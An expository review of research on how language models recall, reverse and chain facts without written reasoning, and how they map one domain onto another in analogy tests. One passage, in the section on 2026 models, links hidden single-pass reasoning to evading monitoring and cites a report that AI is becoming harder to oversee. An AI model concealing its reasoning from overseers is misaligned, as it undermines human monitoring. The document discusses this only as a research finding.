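A model can struggle to recall even a single fact when asked about it in the reverse of the order it learned. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on short sentences about invented celebrities. Some put the name first, such as one introducing Daphne Barrington as the director of a film. Others put the description first, such as one naming the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" as Uriah Hawthorne. Each group had 30 facts, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings that all kept the same order. The researchers then tested each fact in both directions, asking for the description given the name and for the name given the description.

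| Order in the training text | Correct when the question kept that order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The name-first score is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. When given a description from the name-first group, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the list. Larger models and extra wordings didn't help, nor did adding a third group of celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, which might have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed. Models easily reversed a sentence when it was in the prompt, so they could do the logic, but training hadn't stored the fact in a form that let them reverse it.

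Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, but only 33% of the time when given the parent and asked for the child. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son. This test is less controlled, because GPT-4's training text is private and probably puts Cruise's name before his mother's far more often than the reverse.

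The likely cause is next-token training. In a sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington's name, the model learns to predict the film from the name but not the name from the film, because the name comes first. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, and attributes this to rare facts, which may appear in only one order, whereas common facts eventually appear in both. Models trained on every passage twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but the names left intact, did far better on reversed questions with the same amount of computation.

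Later work suggests that such remedies teach the model a second fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models given ordinary next-token training still scored close to zero on reversed questions, even when most of the other facts in the training text appeared in both orders. Two methods that hide words and train the model to restore them did better. On the invented celebrities, a model that reads the words on both sides of a gap reached 86.4%, and a next-token model that was shown each sentence with gaps before the full version reached 45.0%. Both fell to zero when the name was never hidden, because the model then never had to predict it.

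Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for a fact and for its reverse. The two were far apart. Given the difference in activity between two facts, a simple classifier could not tell whether the second was the reverse of the first or some other stored fact. The models seem to have stored the two directions separately, but the researchers looked only for simple linear relationships and could have missed a more complicated link.

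The reversal curse is milder for well-documented facts in current models. In the test by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 was only somewhat worse at recalling Wikipedia facts in reverse, probably because such facts appear on the web in both orders. Many pages about burdock mention hooks, but far fewer pages about hooks mention burdock, and an inventor needs to get from hooks to burdock.

### Two-step questions

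Testing whether a model can combine two facts is harder than testing whether it can reverse one. "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a two-hop question: the first step leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge, the intermediate answer that the question doesn't name. To find out whether a model can take both steps internally, researchers make it answer without a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). Models often fail such questions even when they can answer each half separately.

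A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took two steps, either. Many pages mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, so a model could go straight from the song to the spouse. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this shortcut by inventing 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and putting the two facts in separate documents. For 450 of the pairs, the training text also included the two-step question and its answer, so that the model could learn to combine such facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts.

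The researchers fine-tuned four models, the largest of which was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked them where the spouses in the 243 remaining chains were born. All four had learned the individual facts and did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the steps, but they scored no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

When both facts in a chain appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B answered some two-step questions without writing out intermediate steps. It also answered some when both facts were in the prompt among ten unrelated chains. Balesni and colleagues conclude that models more easily combine facts that people have already put together. That is discouraging for finding a new link between botany and textiles, because nobody has put those facts together.

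A further experiment gave better results. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 invented facts about invented people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked about real properties of Scala. Llama 3 knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-step questions immediately, well above chance, although no document could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator. It would have scored about 64% if it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, so it combined them roughly a third of the time. The researchers could not explain why using one real fact helped so much.

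### Why writing out the middle step helps

A model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. To answer a two-step question at once, it has to find the bridge (the answer to the first step) in a lower layer and use it to look up the second fact in a higher one. If the second fact is stored below the first, the model finds the bridge too late to use it.

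The order in which the layers store the facts can't be the whole explanation. If facts were scattered evenly over the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and the models should have answered about half of the questions. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the lower layers on the first facts and the middle layers on the second, but the model still failed.

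They also suspect that the form in which the bridge appears matters. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output. From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. The internal activity that leads to writing a word may differ from the activity caused by reading it. If the model writes "Hay", the word becomes part of the text and enters at the first layer like any other input. The model can then use all its layers to answer the second question, where Hay was born, in one step.

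Researchers have also looked for the bridge inside the model. They usually use *Patchscopes*, which copies the activity at one point in the network into a separate prompt that gets the model to put it into words. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which a model found the bridge correctly but its higher layers often did not use it.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) complicates the view that models work through the steps in order. It applied the technique to questions that models had answered correctly. On three-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at about layer 5 on average, long before the two middle answers, at about layers 18 and 15. The model may have a direct route from the wording of the question to the answer, or the probe may compute part of the answer itself. Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has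 both a two-step mechanism and a shortcut, which operate alongside each other.

### What models can do in 2026 with written reasoning switched off

Small models have barely improved at combining facts. A November 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models* trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of good public text, then tested them on seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question about one birth year. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. The best models reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came with the question. When the year was stated directly, the models scored at least 99.1%.

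Much larger models do better, even when they must recall every fact. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt built questions from real facts that rarely occur together, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. A model that always gave the most likely answer would score below 5%.

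| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four steps. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts in which Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers carry no information, but they give the model more tokens to calculate over before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two steps and 18% on three. Google doesn't let users turn off this model's reasoning, so Greenblatt counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

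Two of Greenblatt's other tests indicate that models struggle mainly with recalling one fact and then using it to recall another. When he put the necessary facts in the prompt as tables and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 got every two-step and three-step question right and more than three quarters of the four-step ones. Models were also better at adding up several separately recalled facts than at following a chain of the same length.

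GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, goes further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Rohan Subramani compared the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times and checking that the models had used no reasoning tokens. One set of questions required the models to identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani lengthened the chain by describing the city less directly. Each row of the table adds a step to the one above.

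| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the drop from 62% to 20% must come from the length of the chain rather than missing knowledge. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, and he wrote most of the questions himself to make sure Astra had not seen them in training.

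Subramani thinks Astra's looped design may be responsible. The model passes its activity through the same layers more than once, so a bridge found late in the first pass can still be used to look up a fact stored in a low layer. The loop also carries more information from one pass to the next than a single written token can. He reports that OpenAI instead credits the model's greater general intelligence, but he finds this explanation unconvincing because it doesn't include a mechanism.

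Models have also become much better at solving whole problems without written reasoning. Ward, Gould and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 43 sets of questions and measured difficulty by how long a person needs to answer (*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about once a year since 2019, reaching roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5.

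Astra broke that trend. Without writing out its working, it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The best earlier model in the institute's tests solved problems that would take about six minutes. The institute's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published in December 2026, warns that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute expected.

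Models' progress in mathematics doesn't fully carry over to questions that require chaining facts. Subramani notes that someone who knew all the facts could, in under two minutes, answer the questions Astra gets wrong. A competition problem takes a person a long time for reasons such as long calculations, but may require the model to recall few facts in sequence.

### Facts that many documents imply and none states

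Models can sometimes infer a fact that no single document contains. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a model on documents that gave only the distances between known cities and one city referred to by a code name. When asked what the city was, the model answered Paris, with no documents in the prompt and no written reasoning. It could also use that knowledge to answer further questions about the city.

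In other tests, the training text contained only the results of single coin flips, and the model could tell whether the coin was biased. After training on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), it could write down f and calculate its inverse. Success was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with complicated hidden patterns.

This seems to contradict the failure to work out where Russ's spouse was born. The difference is probably in what training rewards. Treating the code name as Paris helps predict every distance in the text, so each document pushes the parameters the same way. Connecting Russ to Showing doesn't help predict either fact about them. The city documents also share a code name. This kind of inference is unlikely to connect a page on burdock with a page on looped cloth, because they have no name in common and no numbers that a shared name would help predict.

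Whether models can combine facts from separate documents matters to developers who filter dangerous subjects out of their training data, because a model may be able to use hints in the remaining text to reconstruct part of what they removed.

### Documents that show a procedure

Combining facts also takes general methods, which models seem to learn differently from facts. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much each document in 2.5 billion tokens of the models' pretraining text had influenced particular answers to factual questions and to questions that required simple mathematics. To do this, they approximated how an answer would change if the document had counted for more in training.

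Each factual question depended on a largely separate set of documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. The same documents tended to influence many math questions of the same type, and they usually didn't contain the answers. Many of them showed how to solve that type of problem with a formula or code, so a document that works through one problem can help with others that have different numbers.

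The sample is a small part of the models' training data. School mathematics also has unusually explicit procedures, and a craft procedure, such as testing whether a hook will hold, may not be spread across documents in the same way.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract, structured sequences that contain no facts about the world before training them on ordinary language, code or mathematics. This improved the later training in several fields. "Procedural" here refers to artificial exercises, not worked examples that people wrote, so the result doesn't confirm Ruis and colleagues' finding. But it shows that a model can learn some methods for handling information separately from the information itself.

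### A chain from burdock to cloth

Suppose a model has read in one document that burdock burrs end in tiny hooks and in another that terry cloth, the fabric of bath towels, has loops of yarn all over it. Someone asks which cloth a burr would stick to best. The model needs three steps:

burdock → hooks → loops → terry cloth

The first step follows the order of the botany text. The second is general knowledge about how hooks hold, which a model could learn from pages on fishing or crochet. The third reverses the textile text, which starts from terry cloth. If the model has stored both specialist facts, GPT-5's recall rates for stored Wikipedia facts, 82.9% in the direction of the source text and 74% in reverse, give a rough idea of its chances. Assuming the middle step never fails and the other two succeed or fail independently,

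0.829 × 0.74 ≈ 0.61

This estimate applies to a model that writes out each step. A model that has to answer at once also has to pass each result on internally, which small models mostly can't do. Writing out the steps also gives the model a word to search for, "loops". A query for fabrics with loops will find terry cloth, so document lookup can replace the weaker of the two recalls.

A request for a coat fastener that opens with a tug starts from a function, so the model also has to recall the fact in the botany text in reverse, and the same calculation gives 0.74 × 0.74, or about 0.55. That figure assumes the model has already thought of hooks and loops. The two-step and three-step questions in these tests all state which facts to connect, whereas a question about a coat mentions neither plants nor hooks.

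## How models map one domain onto another, and how they score on tests of it

A model that has recalled both the burr and the looped cloth still has to work out how their parts correspond. Psychologists have a fairly precise account of how people do this, which researchers have used to look for mappings inside language models and to design tests of analogy.

### Structure-mapping theory

Gentner's theory, as Petersen and colleagues summarise it, separates attributes from relations. An attribute, such as the greenness of a burr, describes a single object, while a relation connects two or more objects, as when a hook catches a loop.

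| Shared attributes | Shared relations | Gentner's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Literal similarity | A burdock burr and a cocklebur |
| Many | Few | Mere appearance | A burdock burr and a small green pom-pom |
| Few | Many | Analogy | A burdock burr and a hook-and-loop fastener |

Real comparisons often fall between these types.

People making an analogy ignore attributes and look for matching relations, but any two situations share many relations that don't help. For example, a burr is smaller than a dog, and a button is smaller than a coat. Under Gentner's systematicity principle, people favour relations that belong to a system connected by higher-order relations (relations between relations), the most useful of which is cause.

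Water flow and heat flow are a standard example of mapping one domain onto another. Suppose a pipe joins a tall, full beaker to a nearly empty vial, and a metal bar joins a cup of hot coffee to an ice cube.

| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Beaker | Coffee | Objects matched by role |
| Vial | Ice cube | Objects matched by role |
| Pipe | Metal bar | Objects matched by role |
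| Water | Heat | Objects matched by role |
| Pressure is higher in the beaker than in the vial | Temperature is higher in the coffee than in the ice | Relation kept |
| The difference in pressure makes water flow | The difference in temperature makes heat flow | Higher-order relation kept |
| Water is wet and transparent | – | Attribute dropped |
| The beaker is wider than the vial | – | Relation dropped, because it causes nothing here |

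The part that carries over has the same form in both domains:

CAUSE [ GREATER (pressure of beaker, pressure of vial), FLOW (water, beaker to vial) ]

CAUSE [ GREATER (temperature of coffee, temperature of ice), FLOW (heat, coffee to ice) ]

Someone who understands water but not heat can now draw conclusions about heat. Water stops flowing once the pressures are equal, even if the beaker still holds far more water than the vial. Heat should therefore stop flowing once the temperatures are equal, whichever object holds more of it. This conclusion is correct. A lukewarm bath holds much more thermal energy than a cup of hot coffee, but heat still flows from the coffee into the bath.

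Comparing heat to water also leads to the false conclusion that rubbing two objects together shouldn't make more heat, since stirring water doesn't make more water. Eighteenth-century scientists who thought of heat as a fluid, which they called caloric, had trouble explaining why rubbing produces heat.

Both conclusions follow from the same table, and telling which one is wrong requires knowledge of heat. A good mapping suggests what may be true in the target domain, but those suggestions still need to be checked there.

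Petersen and colleagues describe three later additions to the theory: each part should match only one other part, the matched parts should have somewhat similar meanings, and the mapping should serve the person's purpose. The psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard treated these as pressures on a mapping, not strict rules. Purpose matters a great deal in engineering. A strict reading of Gentner would drop the stiffness of a burr's hook because it is an attribute, but de Mestral's fastener didn't work until he found a material that was stiff enough.

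People may also have to redescribe a situation before they can match it to another. Someone who remembers the solar system as objects circling a central force may connect it with an atom more easily than someone who remembers it as objects held together by gravity. Similarly, a model may link burrs to fasteners more easily if its training text describes how burrs grip than if it only describes how they spread seeds.

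### Where a model stores the relation

Researchers can test whether a model represents relations separately from attributes. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, used incomplete analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They built 50,000 of these from a database of related pairs. They then removed analogies if the model couldn't supply both facts when asked directly, so that missing knowledge couldn't explain a wrong answer. They also removed those the model completed correctly without the first pair, since "Orwell" is a likely word after "*1984* is to" anyway.

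For each of three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers then sampled 500 analogies that the model got right and 500 that it got wrong. Models draw on earlier tokens through attention, so they blocked the last token from attending to one earlier position at a time. Blocking attention to *Persuasion* made little difference, but blocking attention to "Jane Austen" or *1984* in the middle and upper layers changed many answers.

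Lee and colleagues next used Patchscopes, the technique that turns internal activity into words, to see what those two positions contained. They could read off attributes of Austen and *1984* about equally often whether or not the model answered correctly, but the relation "author of" was much easier to find when it did. This fits Gentner's distinction between attributes and relations, since a model can represent many attributes of two things and still fail an analogy because it hasn't represented how they are connected.

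The researchers tested whether representing the relation is enough by taking analogies the models had got wrong and replacing the first pair with one from a correctly answered analogy that used the same relation. If the model still failed, they copied its internal activity for the second item ("Jane Austen") to the position of the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected in total | Corrected by a better first pair | Remaining wrong answers corrected by copying |
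|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 61.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.3% | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.8% | 32.3% | 25.9% |

Giving the model a better first pair corrected only about a third of the errors. In most of the others, the model didn't apply the relation to the new item even with a first pair that had worked elsewhere. Applying a relation was therefore at least as much of an obstacle as identifying it. According to earlier work that Lee and colleagues cite, people mainly struggle to identify the relation and then apply it fairly easily.

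The copying figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best. The experiment also covered only three relations (author, composer and official language), each linking a thing to a name, whereas an inventor has to transfer a mechanism with several connected parts.

### How matching stories line up

Lee and colleagues also studied analogies between short stories, which have more parts to match. Each question gave a story and two candidates. One candidate had the same underlying structure as the story, and the other was a distractor that shared the story's nouns. The model saw each question twice, with the candidates' order reversed the second time, and had to choose correctly both times.

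A simple classifier that read the activity in layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5 14B could tell analogous pairs from merely similar-sounding ones with an average accuracy of 82.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then measured how well the tokens of two stories lined up:

alignment = mutual best matches / tokens in the shorter story

Two tokens from different stories are a mutual best match if each has the internal representation most similar to the other's among all the tokens in its own story. If one story has 20 tokens, the other has 25, and eight pairs match, the alignment is 8/20, or 0.4. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs".

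When the model chose correctly, the original story lined up better with its analogue than with the distractor, most clearly in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the original lined up better with the distractor in most layers. People make a similar mistake when surface resemblance misleads them.

The measurement is a correlation, so better alignment could result from the model understanding the stories rather than from how it compares them. The score also counts matching tokens whether or not the relations between them match.

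### Distant domains arranged alike

Lee and colleagues looked for mappings while a model was comparing two things. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, asked whether a model already stores distant domains in matching arrangements before anyone prompts it to compare them.

A model represents a concept as a long list of numbers, or vector. To get a vector for "boiling water", the researchers averaged the model's activity over texts about boiling water and subtracted the average over similar texts without it. They then calculated the difference between every two concepts in the same domain, which they call a move:

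move from x to y = vector of y − vector of x

The move from icy to boiling water should correspond to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. Cowley and colleagues asked whether the moves in one domain resemble each other in the same pattern as those in the other. They did not expect corresponding moves to point the same way. If the patterns match, and the move from icy to boiling water is more like the move from cold to hot than the move from cool to warm, then the move from 1 °C to 100 °C is also more like the move from 8 °C to 55 °C than the move from 15 °C to 35 °C.

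They measured the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the pairs of moves by similarity gives the same order in both domains. For 18 water words and Celsius temperatures in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the correlation was 0.62. Shuffling the labels gave 0.31 on average and exceeded 0.41 only one time in 20. Corresponding moves were nearly at right angles. The two domains therefore have a similar shape but different orientations.

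The same method worked for three common English metaphors: argument as war (attack and criticise), ideas as food (digest and comprehend) and importance as size (tiny and negligible). The vectors came from texts that used the words only in their literal senses, so "attack" meant an armed assault. The agreement also held in two 32-billion-parameter models, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3, although it was inconsistent for ideas as food.

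The method mostly failed on professions, the case that looks most like Gentner's. Doctor, patient and clinic should match lawyer, client and law firm, but only two of ten pairs of professions agreed better than chance. Cowley and colleagues suspect professions are too close together, so their other similarities obscure the matching roles. Each profession also had only six concepts, so the test had little statistical power.

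All the metaphors that worked had certainly appeared in the models' training data. The researchers chose common analogies because pretraining text is full of them, such as attacking arguments and digesting ideas. The results suggest that models absorb the analogies people already use. Nobody has shown matching arrangements for burrs and coat fasteners in a model that had never read about Velcro.

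The method can't search for new analogies either, because a person has to specify in advance which concepts correspond. It also doesn't show that a model uses the arrangement when it reasons. Many of the temperature vectors were poor at steering the model's output towards the intended temperature, which casts some doubt on how well they represent temperature. However, removing the weakest vectors did not change the main conclusions.

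### GPT-3 against students

The best-known test of analogy in language models comes from *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which compared a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means that GPT-3 had higher odds of answering correctly than the students.

| Task | What the solver does | Odds ratio, GPT-3 to students |
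|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | Work out the missing cell in a three-by-three grid of digits | 1.88 |
| Letter strings | If abcd becomes abce, say what ijkl becomes | 1.76 |
| Story analogies | Choose which of two stories shares the causes and effects of a third | 0.37 |

GPT-3 also matched or beat people on most sets of word analogies.

The story task is the closest to structure-mapping theory, because both candidate stories share simple relations with the original but only one shares its causal structure. The materials came from an earlier study by Gentner and colleagues. This was GPT-3's weakest task, and its performance was not reliably better than chance when the stories had different characters and settings. GPT-4 did much better in a preliminary test.

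Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a problem that psychologists have used since the 1940s. A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would damage the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Given only the problem, GPT-3 suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. After reading a story about a general who splits an army among several roads to take a fortress, it gave the correct solution and could match the general to the doctor and the army to the rays. When the researchers added two unrelated stories, it missed the connection until they prompted it to consider the stories, much as people do.

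GPT-3 did badly on a problem from a study in which children had to move gumballs into an out-of-reach bowl using materials such as a cardboard tube. It correctly matched the problem to a story about a genie moving jewels between bottles, but most of its proposed methods made no mechanical sense. A model can therefore get the mapping right and still propose something that wouldn't work, so inventors need to check for this mistake.

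### The dispute over altered alphabets

Critics suspected that GPT-3 did well on letter-string problems because its training text contained so much about the ordinary alphabet. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, had introduced a way to check such suspicions with counterfactual tasks, which keep the procedure for solving a problem but change a familiar convention. GPT-4 and other models of the time scored above chance on most of these tasks, but worse than on the familiar versions.

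*Response* (2023), a critique by Damian Hodel and Jevin West, applied the idea to letter strings with an invented alphabet. GPT-3 did badly, though people still did well. Lewis and Mitchell then ran the most thorough version, on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024).

Some letter-string problems used an alphabet with between two and 20 letters moved to new positions, or with symbols in place of the letters, and showed the solver the new order. On simple problems, these changes sharply lowered the models' scores, while people's stayed high. On complex problems, both did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet, so those results reveal less about the effect of changing it.

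Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell in digit matrices from the bottom right to a random position. The models' scores fell sharply, but people's did not change. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either group's scores. In the story task, the order of the two candidates affected the models' choices but not people's. The models also seemed more sensitive than people to rewording.

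Webb and colleagues had already answered the criticism about alphabets in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that a scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used code to look up the positions and scored about as well as people. Among GPT-4's mistakes, 46% followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data.

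The reply is fairly convincing about letter strings, although GPT-4 with code answered only 120 problems, too few to rule out a modest gap. Lewis and Mitchell's checks showed that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet, so they could apply the new order, but finding one neighbour is easier than keeping track of several positions at once. Difficulty with counting doesn't obviously explain the failures on matrices with a moved gap, which Lewis and Mitchell published after the reply. Those failures look more like dependence on a familiar layout.

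All three GPT models are out of date. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts and did not test models trained to reason before answering. Newer models usually write out intermediate steps, and many can run code, which removes the obstacle that Webb and colleagues identified, so the old scores are weak evidence about what models can do in 2026. The newer tests are harder, and the models fail them in a different way.

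### ARCANA: real objects as rules for coloured grids

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tests far analogy with 200 puzzles. Each puzzle shows three to five pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The format comes from ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests, but most of ARCANA's rules come from recognisable things, such as candles burning down or pulleys lifting weights.

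In one puzzle, teal cells stand for ice, red cells for hot water and blue cells for cold water. The ice melts only where it touches hot water. Both then turn into cold water, and the total number of water cells stays the same. A solver who thinks of melting ice has most of the rule, but the ice in the grid doesn't shrink as it melts, as real ice does.

Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers, and at least six people tried each puzzle. Each student got one attempt per puzzle, while each model got 12, using several prompts. In the table, an answer is correct only if every cell is right.

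| | Solved in at least one of 12 attempts | Single answers that were correct | Puzzles with the analogy correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3% | 17.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.2% | 8.6% | 91.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.7% | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.2% | 1.7% | 37.5% |
| People | – | 58.4% | – |

In the middle column, which is the fairest comparison, people were more than three times as accurate as the best model. 93.5% of the puzzles were solved by at least two people, which means few were impossible. Counting all its attempts, GPT-5.2 also cost more per puzzle than a person, at $11.84 against $6.93.

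Gemini 3 Pro identified the right analogy for 183 of the 200 puzzles, probably counting its best result from several attempts, but solved fewer than a third of the puzzles. Accepting answers that were wrong by only one or two cells raises its score to 43.1% and the human score to 69.0%. This still leaves a gap between how often the model recognised the analogy and how often it carried it out correctly. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of gap in much smaller models with much simpler analogies.

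Identifying the analogy still mattered. In the pulley puzzles, Gemini identified the analogy every time and solved 67%, while GPT-5.2 never identified it and solved none. Models did especially badly on puzzles that required recognising a shape. People solved 92% of the animal puzzles, such as one that requires colouring a cat's eyes, ears and tail red, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 each solved 33%, even when slips were forgiven.

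The scores measure more than analogy. Some people solved puzzles without naming the intended object, because a solver can find a rule from the grids alone. One puzzle is based on Kepler's second law, which says that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, but a solver only needs to notice that the number of purple cells never changes. One researcher also judged by hand which small mistakes to excuse and which analogies were right.

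The four models ran with their default settings, which may have lowered some scores more than others. Claude Opus 4.5 used the fewest tokens per puzzle and scored lowest. All four date from late 2025, and the team did not test any of the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Those may do much better, but they have no published ARCANA scores.

The team also built ConceptSIR, a system that separates proposing analogies from testing them. Gemini proposes several interpretations of a puzzle, based on its colours, shapes, movement and overall appearance, and then suggests related ones. GPT-5.2 writes a program for each interpretation, runs it on the example grids, compares the results with the correct ones and revises the program. ConceptSIR solved 9 of 17 puzzles chosen mainly because the models had rarely or never solved them when asked directly.

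In a puzzle about beads falling into a container, for example, the program needed a rule that the beads pile up as well as a rule for gravity, and the mismatch with the examples helped to reveal this. The sample is small, but it suggests that checking a mapping against examples and trying again makes up for some of a model's trouble in applying it. An inventor has no such examples and has to build a prototype to test a mapping.

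### Ten analogies from two domains

Proposing several analogies helps only if they differ. In ARCANA, Gemini's analogies mentioned gravity for 59 of the 200 puzzles, including some that had nothing to do with falling. People's descriptions mentioned it for 7.

*On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) measured this narrowness directly. The researchers gave ten models short stories, everyday sentences and literary metaphors, and asked for ten analogies to each. Five of the models were commercial (GPT-5.2, Grok 4.5, two versions of Gemini and a version of Claude Sonnet), and five were open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

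GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, then grouped the ten analogies by domain. People who checked a tenth of the data agreed with its grouping 95% of the time. Even when the prompt asked for distinct and diverse analogies, the ten fell into only about two groups on average. Grok 4.5 averaged the most groups, 3.5, and Qwen3 8B averaged fewer than two. For a sentence that began "Don't judge a person", for instance, the models kept using books and quiet rivers.

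Asking a second model for analogies doesn't always help, because the two models may give similar ones. The analogies from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72 on a 0-to-1 measure of similarity between collections of text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's analogies were less similar to those from GPT-5.2 and Claude.

The researchers also tried to make the five open models' output more varied by changing how the models pick each token, but no method was best for every model. One way is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. For Mistral 7B, combining a higher temperature with a limit to the 20 most likely tokens raised the diversity score from 0.33 to 0.53, while quality, which GPT-4o-mini rated out of 5, fell only from 4.32 to 4.21. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the method that produced the most diverse output lowered quality from 4.28 to 3.80.

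Variation in wording is also easier to get than variation in domain. Mistral's diversity score rose by more than half, but the number of domains rose only from 1.97 to 2.27. A setting that affects one token at a time may change how a model describes a book or river without changing the subject it chooses.

Shen and colleagues did not compare the models with people, who also repeat themselves when asked for ten analogies. Their source texts were mostly metaphors and stories, and a practical problem such as a jammed zip might prompt a different range of ideas. Like the ARCANA team, they did not test the strongest models of late 2026. Still, the finding matters for invention, because a model that stays within two familiar domains is unlikely to draw on botany when asked about coats.

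### Whether the answers were in the training data

A model could score well on any of these tests because the answers were in its training data, though for some tasks that is very unlikely. Webb and colleagues invented their digit matrices for the study, so GPT-3 can't have seen them before, but the rules follow Raven's matrices, a famous intelligence test that many websites explain. The letter-string problems are older, and Hodel and West argued that similar ones may have been online.

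The tumour problem appears in many psychology textbooks, but GPT-3 evidently didn't recall the published solution, because it gave a different answer when it was given the problem alone. A newer model with better recall could well produce the converging rays without the general's story, and the story would then no longer test analogy.

Shen and colleagues checked for memorised test items by hiding some of the words in each text and having the models fill them in. Even with 80% of the words visible, the best model restored only 14% of the texts exactly. This is good evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but a model can learn an analogy without memorising a particular sentence. Every model has learned the proverb "Don't judge a book by its cover", which probably explains some of the repetition the researchers found.

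ARCANA's puzzles were new when the team ran its tests, so copied answers can't explain the scores. The team has since published all 200, and later models may train on them. One remedy is Lewis and Mitchell's method of keeping the relations in a problem and changing everything else.

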